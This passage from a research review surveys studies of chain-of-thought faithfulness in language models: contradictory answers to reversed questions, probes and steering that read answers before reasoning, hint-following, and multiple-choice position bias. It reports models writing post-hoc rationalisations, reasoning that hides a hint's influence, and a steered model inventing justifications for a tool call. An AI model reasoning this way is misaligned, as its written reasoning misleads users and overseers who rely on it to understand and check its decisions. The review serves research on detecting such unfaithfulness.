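| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 17.6% |
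| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |

A language model sorted the pairs into these patterns, and its labels are rough. The human readers agreed with 79% of its labels for changed facts, 52% for flipped answers and 32% for switched arguments. Some of the disputed flips were real ones that the readers had missed, as a second check showed. Because agreement on switched arguments was so low, the differences between models in that column may reflect the labelling as much as the models.

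### Chance, ambiguity and forced choices

To check that the contradictions were real, the researchers collected 100 replies per question from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. On average, 76% of these models' unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, with a low of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. About a quarter of the pairs had therefore met the criteria partly by chance.

The leans behind the contradictions were much more stable. GPT-4o-mini's overall rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% as the sampling temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the same templates (combinations of a property and a comparison) produced the contradictions each time. The size and direction of the lean varied by template. A model could favour Yes on one property and No on another, which a general preference for one of the two words would not explain.

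Ambiguous questions are a more serious concern. If a city has one area within its official limits and another for its whole urban area, a model may answer Yes to both versions of a question and have a source for each. The researchers used a language model to remove such questions. As they revised its instructions five times, rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so ambiguity explained much of the early results. One of the researchers then checked 300 of the remaining pairs and judged 2% ambiguous. A second reader checked 200 of the same pairs and judged 1.5% ambiguous.

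For GPT-4o-mini, 2% is too little to matter much, but nine of the 16 rates in the study are below 2%. If the few ambiguous pairs are also the most likely to draw the same answer twice, they could make up a large share of the best models' contradictions. In one of the study's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens said that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. The pair is ambiguous because published figures for Mérida's area range from 27 to 59 square kilometres.

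Requiring a Yes or No could also produce contradictions by forcing a model to guess. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test with five models and told them to answer "N/A" if neither answer was clearly correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku's contradiction rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's halved to 1.03%. GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 13.49% to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 1.84% to 2.01%. Forced guessing therefore explains much of the problem in some models but almost none of it in others.

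### Do different wordings recall different facts?

Arcuschin and colleagues call this behaviour "implicit post-hoc rationalization" because they think the model leans toward an answer before it generates reasons for it. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that the model contradicts itself because it recalls facts unreliably.

One of their examples fits this rival account well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking almost always answered Yes both when asked whether the 1999 film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* and when asked the reverse. It kept the date of *Taal* fixed and moved the other film to before or after it. When the researchers asked directly when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, the model's answers ranged from 1987 to 2013. Because it had no consistent date for the film, a small influence from the words "released later than" might have changed the year it produced.

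One of several reasons the researchers give for preferring their own account is that models often cite the correct value in one version and a wrong value in the other, as if they chose facts to suit the answer. This is weak evidence, because the criteria select pairs in which the model is mostly right on one question and mostly wrong on its reverse. If the model's conclusions follow from the facts it cites, those facts must differ between the two versions, whatever caused the difference.

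Pairs in which the model switched arguments without changing its facts are better evidence, since different recall cannot explain them. They made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across eight models, but this figure depends on the least reliable of the labels. The distinction between a fact and an argument is also unclear. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes reasoned that American ZIP codes increase from west to east, and the opposite for the reversed question. The researchers count this as a switched argument, but the direction is also a fact that the model may recall differently.

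Traces of the lean appear in the model's internal states before it reasons, which fits both accounts. An early lean could influence the final answer directly, or it could influence which facts the model recalls before answering.

The set of four questions offers another clue. Suppose that X is in fact longer than Y. A model that simply favours the word Yes and a model that tends to recall a larger value for whichever thing comes first would answer as follows:

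| Question | Correct answer | Favours Yes | Recalls a larger value for the first thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is X longer than Y? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Y longer than X? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is X shorter than Y? | No | Yes | No |
| Is Y shorter than X? | Yes | Yes | No |

The "shorter" questions can distinguish the two models, unlike the "longer" ones. In the data from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, some properties had similar shares of Yes answers for both comparisons, which is what a preference for the word "Yes" would produce. For other properties, the share depended on the comparison. No single habit seems to explain the answers across all the templates.

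### Comparing a model's answers with its own facts

A more direct test is to ask a model for each value separately, then ask it to compare the two things. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* with ten open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, they asked how long each of two rivers is, then asked which is longer, which isn't a yes-or-no question. They covered ten properties, including mountain height and city population.

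The models often contradicted their own numbers. They would have been right more often if they had compared the values they gave when asked about each thing separately, so a lack of knowledge does not explain all the errors. To find out what else influenced the choices, the researchers selected a sample in which several cues varied independently, including the order of the two names, which name was better known, and whether the model's own numbers ranked them correctly. Order was the strongest surface cue in every model. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was about twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model favoured.

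Reversing a question detects a preference for one position, because that preference produces contradictory answers, but it does not detect a preference for the more famous option. A model that always picks the better-known river as the longer one will name the same river in either order, even though it will often be wrong.

These results count against the view that models always recall two values and compare them, but wording may still affect recall. When Lehmann and colleagues asked for the same number in three different ways, the answers varied, most in the smaller models. The values a model recalls during a comparison may therefore differ from those it gives when asked for each one separately.

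Letting three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and raised how often their answers agreed with their own numbers by a similar amount. Lehmann and colleagues read some of the chains of thought and found signs of both accounts. In many, the model appeared to choose first and then produce numbers to match. In others, it recalled numbers that differed from its separate answers. They did not count how often each happened.

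An experiment that separates the two accounts would have to control the facts that appear in the model's reasoning. It could take the values that a model wrote for one version of the question, insert them at the start of its chain of thought for the reverse, and let it continue. If different recall causes the contradictions, most of them should disappear. If the model settles on an answer before it reasons, it should often ignore the inserted values, find a new argument, or give a final answer that does not follow from them. This design is better than putting the correct values in the prompt, which would make the question too easy for a lean toward one answer to matter much.

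### Leans in newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on yes/no questions that can be answered from the prompt alone. For example, the prompt may state that Savir is probably going to be at the party, then ask either whether Savir might be there (Yes) or whether it is certain that Savir will be there (No). The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available.

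Each model's score is the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is Yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is No. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. On questions without a negation, Sonnet 4.6 was right 99.4% of the time when the answer was Yes and 64.8% when it was No. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate when the answer was Yes (67.1%) than when it was No (88.7%), while Opus 4.7 was nearly balanced, with 89.2% for Yes and 87.0% for No.

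The No questions may be harder than the Yes questions, in which case these gaps overstate how strongly the models lean toward one answer. The No questions test different inferences, including the fallacy of concluding that two things are probably both true because each is probable on its own.

Negating a question reverses its answer and keeps the inference the same, but the negated question can be ambiguous. Opus 4.7 was right on 78.1% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but on only 20.8% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was consistently reading the second kind of question in a way that the answer key counts as wrong. Hasan and colleagues point out that English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so a Yes may mean that the statement is correct.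 At least part of the wording effect is therefore a disagreement between the model and the answer key about what the question means.

The test still suggests that recall isn't the whole explanation. The smallest Qwen3 model answered Yes to almost everything, even though there were no facts for it to misremember. Newer models also still lean toward one answer on moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a much smaller lean in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting than with reasoning off. But Hasan and colleagues measured direct answers, and a lean in direct answers may not persist after a long chain of thought.

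### Training against contradictions

Reversed pairs could also be used in training. Arcuschin and colleagues propose penalising a model for giving the same answer to both questions in a pair, which would not require anyone to know the correct answer. They have not tested this, and a model could avoid the penalty by answering both questions wrongly.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict how the first will answer an altered version of the question. The first model may keep its bias as long as the bias is evident in its reasoning. When the alteration removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, training improved detection of the cue's influence by 35 points on a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With more general alterations,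 such as changing "most" to "least" or asking about different things, predictions improved by only about 2 points.

The 35-point gain that Arcuschin and colleagues attribute to inverting questions comes from the planted cues. The smaller figure is closer to what a test with reversed pairs would measure, and it suggests that biases without an identifiable cue are much harder to reveal. As with the position bias that Chua and colleagues studied, the training worked best when the prompt contained specific text for the model to ignore or mention.

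Many decisions have no logical reverse to test against. For these, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest features that might influence a decision, then checks whether changing each feature alters the outcome even though it is not given as a reason in the chain of thought. In seven models that judged job, loan and university applications, the method found unmentioned effects of gender and race, which earlier work had identified by hand, and also of how formally the application was written.

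## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

When a language model could answer a question without writing out its reasoning, it often settles on an answer before it writes any. On problems that take several steps, the answer mostly forms while the model writes. Researchers have found this by predicting answers from models' internal states and, in some cases, by altering those states to change the answers. They have not yet shown that a question's form causes an answer to settle early.

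### How a probe predicts the answer

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal state, a list of usually a few thousand numbers called activations. To look for early answers, a researcher records the state at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and uses a probe to try to predict the model's final answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use a difference-of-means probe, one of the simplest kinds. They had each model answer 500 training questions with a chain of thought and sorted the questions by the model's final answer. For each group they averaged the states recorded before the reasoning, then subtracted one average from the other:

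w = (average state before a Yes) − (average state before a No).

The result, w, is a direction that leads from typical No states towards typical Yes states. A new question with state x gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

Suppose each state had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for Yes and (1, 2) for No. Then w would be (2, −1). A question with state (4, 1) would score 0.76 and one with state (1, 3) would score −0.14, so the first would be more likely to be answered Yes.

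The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer Yes than to a randomly chosen question it went on to answer No. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three Yes questions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and two No questions score 0.4 and 0.1, the Yes question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

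The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score, as a constant lean towards Yes like the template bias in the earlier illustration does, leaves it unchanged. The probe also predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses the same kind of target and notes that a model can therefore commit early to a wrong answer.

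### How steering tests for a cause

A high AUC shows that a model's state contains information about the coming answer, but the model might not use that information. Steering tests this by adding the probe's direction to the state while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw.

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards Yes and a negative one towards No.

Any large enough change to a model's state can disrupt it and alter its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore also steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it. If w changes many more answers than these vectors do, its effect depends on its direction and not just its length.

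### Early answers in small models

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. In four tasks with two possible answers each, the models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from a description of the order of three objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers randomised which letter, A or B, stood for Yes, so the probes could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

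| Task | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUC before reasoning, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes worked best on tasks where a chain of thought improved accuracy least. In every model, AUC was lowest on logical deduction, where a chain of thought raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This is expected if the models work out such answers while they write.

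Even when a model's answer is readable before it reasons, later text can change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a version containing a subtle mistake, 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms changed to the opposite answer, even though the models had a readable answer beforehand and did not need to write out any reasoning for that task.

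The ellipsis test does not show exactly when an answer forms. It changed few answers even on logical deduction, where the probes did poorly. The replacement text ended in "So the best answer is:", and a model can do computation at each of those extra tokens. The test also used only questions the model had originally got right.

In every model and on every task, steering along w changed more answers than steering in a random direction. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors disturbed them less. With random vectors, the share of answers changed generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected if strong steering reduces a model to guessing between two options.

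The steered models sometimes wrote reasoning that supported their new answers, an error Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One model had judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. More often, the answer did not follow from the reasoning, which they call non-entailment. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

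In a random sample of 200 steered answers, a judging model found 47 with false premises (confabulation), 40 with a conclusion that did not follow from the premises (non-entailment), and another 108 with both faults. Cox and colleagues argue that when a false argument is coherent, the model's reasoning is intact but directed towards a particular answer. However, the 108 answers with both faults suggest that steering often damaged the reasoning as well.

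They also steered at every token the model wrote, including the final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards the word Yes or No. The lime example is equally consistent with this explanation and with an answer chosen in advance. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would distinguish the two, but they leave this to future work.

The results did not carry over well to the one reasoning model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. An answer can therefore be readable in a model's state even if the model does not depend on it, at least not in a way that this kind of steering can change.

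### Decisions about using a tool

Other reasoning models do seem to settle one kind of decision early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool (an external function such as a weather lookup) or reply without one, using two benchmarks. Probes predicting this decision before the first token of reasoning had an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

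Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered along the difference between the average states before a tool call and before a reply without one. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Stopped making a tool call | Started making a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
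| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. Qwen3 was harder to steer with reasoning switched off, and its decisions changed in 18% to 29% of cases, possibly because the steering acted on every token and so had more chances to take effect during a long chain of thought.

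When steering led to a tool call, the model often invented a justification. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3 explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. On When2Call, steering led Qwen3 to make 62 new tool calls. Two judging models agreed on how to classify 58 of them, and they placed 53 of those 58 in the category for invented facts, default values or user intentions.

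The early signal may arise simply because the prompt lists the available tools, and a model can often tell from the list alone whether one of them fits. The BFCL test also combines two collections, one in which the tools never match the request and one in which they do. A probe might partly be detecting differences in how the collections were written, which would be an effect of form.

### Easy and hard questions

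Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked answers through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage they used a probe to predict the final answer, and separately cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. They also used another language model as a monitor, which read the text so far and reported an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one.

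On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing although its internal state already reveals a confident answer. They measure this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gain accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

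Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. On the same MMLU questions, probes could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek models earlier than those of smaller ones. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

"Performative" may be too harsh for some of this reasoning. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check each option, and a model that did the same would be scored as performative. Expressions of doubt in the text also tended to match the internal signal. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in an answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. The model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. In one of the others, the model first favoured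 an answer that is right for Python 2, then noticed that the question was about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

Some early answers may also come from memory of the test. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that on MATH, which was public before the tested models were trained, a probe may partly detect memorised answer patterns. The original MMLU has been public for years, so the same concern applies to it.

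In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues generated arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" to avoid memorised answers. They trained a separate probe to predict each variable's value at each layer and position. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A only 17.9%. During the reasoning, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. In nine models, no probe for A exceeded 26% before the reasoning.

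Kudo and colleagues also copied internal states from one problem into another and checked whether the model gave the first problem's answer. It often did when the states came from the reasoning, but copying states from the problem statement had little effect. The answers therefore depended on the written steps. They see no conflict with the earlier work on probes, because most of Cox and colleagues' tasks need only factual or common knowledge, and those probes also did poorly on the task that needed working out.

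A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the answer may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance accuracy when they applied ordinary linear probes to single positions in the middle of long reasoning, but they succeeded with a probe that combined the states at all positions so far. The copying experiment matters because it does not depend on a probe.

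### Forcing an early answer

Researchers can make a model answer partway through its reasoning without access to its internal states. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence by closing the reasoning, adding the start of an answer and recording what the model gave. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These figures combine very different tasks. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

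| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

Numeric answers usually changed, in line with the arithmetic experiments. In another test, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when a model reached the correct answer, it could already give it after the first reasoning step in fewer than 4% of cases.

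Reasoning can raise the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself, for example from 40% to 95%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found this kind of effect in forecasting. On 67% of questions, the model's immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. But the model initially spread its probability over several candidates, and reasoning mostly concentrated it on the leading one.

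Models also abandon early answers. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all". EXAONE-Deep chose this reading in 61.5% of cases when made to answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in only 17.9% by the end of its reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) found signs of a wrong default answer even in a handful of runs that ended correctly.

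### Early signs of following a hint

None of these experiments shows what settled an early answer. A planted hint makes the cause easier to establish, as in the earlier experiments with biased prompts. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag naming the correct choice. They called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and excluded responses whose chain of thought mentioned the hint.

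Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted which responses would involve motivated reasoning before the model began to reason, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They also tried to separate models that switched because of the hint from models that would have chosen the hinted option anyway. On this second task, the pre-reasoning probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought.

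In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, barely better than chance in the middle, and with 95% accuracy near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer, which would mean the hint influences the model late in the reasoning as well as at the start.

A model that does not know the answer is more likely to follow a hint, so these probes may partly be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering, and say future work should test whether the features their probes rely on cause the behaviour. They also leave open whether the results extend to biases without an explicit hint, which include template artifacts.

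### The probe for template bias

Arcuschin and colleagues trained a probe to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B answered Yes across a template's questions, such as those about which of two books is longer, rather than its answer to an individual question. The probe made this prediction from the model's state on a single question. They left out one of the 29 datasets at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the templates from the missing one.

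They measured its error by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ(actual share − predicted share)² / Σ(actual share − average share)².

A perfect probe scores 0, and one that always predicts the average share of Yes answers scores 1. The best score was 0.33, using the model's state after layer 44 at a colon in the prompt, before the reasoning began. The probe therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model said Yes.

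This is the most direct evidence that a template's lean toward an answer can be detected early, but it has weaknesses. Arcuschin and colleagues searched layers 20 to 80 at 11 positions and reported the best combination, so the result looks somewhat better than it would in a fresh test. Several of the datasets also concern the latitude or longitude of places in the United States, so when one is left out, the training data still include similar ones.

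The colon at which the probe reads the model's state may also come before the question. In the prompt the researchers print for these questions, the only fixed colon comes after the topic and before the question. If they used that colon, the state there cannot reflect the question, because it depends only on the text up to that point. The probe would then be predicting the lean from the topic, before the model has seen which two things it must compare. A topic could be associated with many Yes answers because the model favours Yes, because it recalls certain kinds of facts unreliably, or for some other reason.

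The probe was also trained to predict an average, so its results do not show that the early signal predicts which particular questions the model gets wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest steering along the probe's direction to see whether the lean and the contradictions change, but they did not do this.

### Early does not mean wrong

A model that can answer a question without reasoning will also have the answer in its internal state before it reasons. In Cox and colleagues' test of social acceptability, the AUC was at least 0.993 in every model. The models were right 79% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reasoning hardly changed that, so most of these early answers were correct.

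The template cannot explain the high AUC, because all the questions in a task share the same one. The probe must be separating Yes answers from No answers using something that varies between questions, which is mostly their content. A template could still push every answer in a task towards Yes, but the AUC would not reveal it.

Steering can show that a model uses an early signal, but not whether that signal comes from the question's content, its wording or both. Altering the signal could change the answer in any of these cases.

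On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could predict the answers of larger models earlier than those of smaller ones. In the experiment with reversed questions, larger models mostly contradicted themselves less. If early answers were usually template artifacts, one would expect larger models to contradict themselves more. This is only a rough check, because the two studies used different models and questions.

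A question's form can also affect the answer after the reasoning is written. In most of the contradictory pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, the model seemed to reason soundly and then give the wrong final word. A probe applied before the reasoning could miss this kind of artifact.

### An experiment that would connect form to early answers

To show that form settles answers early, an experimenter would have to combine reversed questions with probes and steering. The first step is to train a probe to predict the log-odds of Yes from the state just before the reasoning, using many templates with equal numbers of Yes and No answers, and to test it on templates it has not seen. If s₁ is its prediction for a question and s₂ its prediction for the reverse, then

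form part = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 and content part = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

This is the same calculation that separated bias from evidence in the model's answers, applied to its internal state. Suppose the predictions for one pair of questions are +2.0 and −1.8. The form part is 0.1 and the content part is 1.9, so the model has consistent early answers to the two questions. If the predictions for another pair are +1.8 and +1.0, the form part is 1.4 and the content part is 0.4. The model's early answer is Yes to both questions, and one of those answers must be wrong. An ordinary probe would show a fairly confident early answer to all four questions.

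The next step is to check whether a large form part predicts which pairs the model will contradict itself on. The experimenter would then steer against the form part but not the content part. The steering should act only on the prompt, so that it cannot directly change the final word. The experimenter would also record which facts the model cites, because wording might affect the answer by changing what the model recalls.

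| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The form part is near zero, but the model still contradicts itself | Form takes effect during the reasoning or at the final word |
| The form part is large, but removing it changes nothing | The lean is readable early, but the model does not depend on it |
| Removing it ends the contradictions and changes the facts the model cites | Form acts at least partly through what the model recalls |
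| Removing it ends the contradictions while the cited facts stay the same | Form settles the answer early, and the argument follows |

Steering with random vectors of equal length would show whether the direction matters. A second control would check that steering does not just make the model say Yes or No more often to every question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a check of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1 and found that adding the study's steering vectors did not increase Yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers No. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found much the same in a Qwen and a Llama model, but Yes answers became far more common on false questions closely related to the main test. The control questions should therefore include some that resemble the comparisons, such as ones with obvious answers.

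The experiment needs a model that contradicts itself often enough to study and whose internal states researchers can inspect. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of contradictions, but outside researchers cannot inspect its states. Arcuschin and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for their probe, but Qwen 32B, another open-weight model they tested, would be a better choice because it had about 218 contradictory pairs, compared with 101 for Llama.

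## How much do the order and labels of the options matter?

Moving the correct answer to a different position has changed one small model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. For large recent models, the change is usually 1 to 12 points on English questions, and most models shift less when they reason first.

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list or its letter. A model might favour whichever option comes last, or it might favour D wherever D appears. An ordinary four-option test can't distinguish the two, because the last option is always D. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 questions about scientific papers and chose D 22 times but A only 8 times. Asking each question in three orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92% (four more correct answers), but didn't show whether the system preferred the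 last place or the letter D.

### Early findings

In 2023, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reordered the options given to GPT-4 and InstructGPT. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a resulting performance loss of 13% to 75%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right and also favors options in certain positions.

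Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models in the same year. They moved every correct answer in MMLU to one slot, then to the next, and recorded the accuracy (in %) each time:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

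When every correct answer was moved to A, llama-30B beat gpt-3.5-turbo, which had been 14 points ahead in the original order. The models' preferences for particular letters followed no common pattern, even among models of different sizes trained on the same data, so a surplus of one letter in that data can't be the whole cause.

### Telling place from letter

Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate a model's preference for certain letters from its preference for certain positions. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. In one experiment they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any letter could then appear in any position, so any remaining difference between letters had to come from the letters themselves. The standard deviation fell only slightly,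 to 5.1. In the other experiment they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that letter preference is the main cause of the bias, and criticised Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for blaming position without testing the effect of removing the letters.

Other models fit this conclusion less well. Removing the option letters left a pronounced bias in Llama-30B and falcon-40B, and it slightly increased the bias of llama-2-70B on MMLU, perhaps because that model's preferences for certain letters and certain positions had partly cancelled each other out.

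Removing the letters also changes how the model has to reply, so the experiment changes two things. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates their effects for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Scoring the text of each option while leaving the letters in the prompt made the answers more consistent, and removing the letters helped further. The order of the options still affected the answers after both changes.

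*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Zheng and colleagues, that a model's preference for an option depends mainly on the option's position and only secondarily on its label. Models saw the options from Ukrainian legal exams without the questions, labelled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time whichever labels were used. It chose the last option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits.

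The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Zheng and colleagues also tried lower-case letters and digits, and found no large reduction in bias. But a new set of labels still runs in order, so a model that avoids A because it is the first label could avoid 1 for the same reason. Replacing the labels therefore rules out a preference for a particular token but not for a label's rank, which makes shuffling the labels the better test.

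Giving a model identical options with no letters isolates the effect of position more cleanly. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) studies Laya, a small model that puts the same marker before every option and computes a score for each instead of writing text. Laya's developers had noted in their code that its scores for five identical options had a spread of 3.59, which neither content nor letters can explain.

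Letter labels can weaken a model's preference for a position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions, and almost every model rarely put the correct answer at D. Without the letters, the models put the correct answer first more often.

Some order effects come from neither a preference for a place nor a preference for a letter. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), each question had 20 options, of which only three were serious candidates. Rearranging the other 17, while the candidates kept their places and letters, changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, so the surrounding options must have affected the choice among the candidates. Swapping only the three candidates changed 14.0%. The dispute over place and letter probably has no single answer, because the influence of each seems to vary with the model, the labels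 and the form of reply.

### Forcing the answer into each slot

The broadest recent measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran eight models on all of MMLU four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and then D for every question, or 56,168 prompts per run. Their measure is the gap between the best and worst slot:

Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

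The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results don't distinguish the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. The table gives Δ in percentage points, measured with the models' thinking modes switched off. "Reasoning" here means the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included examples of it.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
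|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
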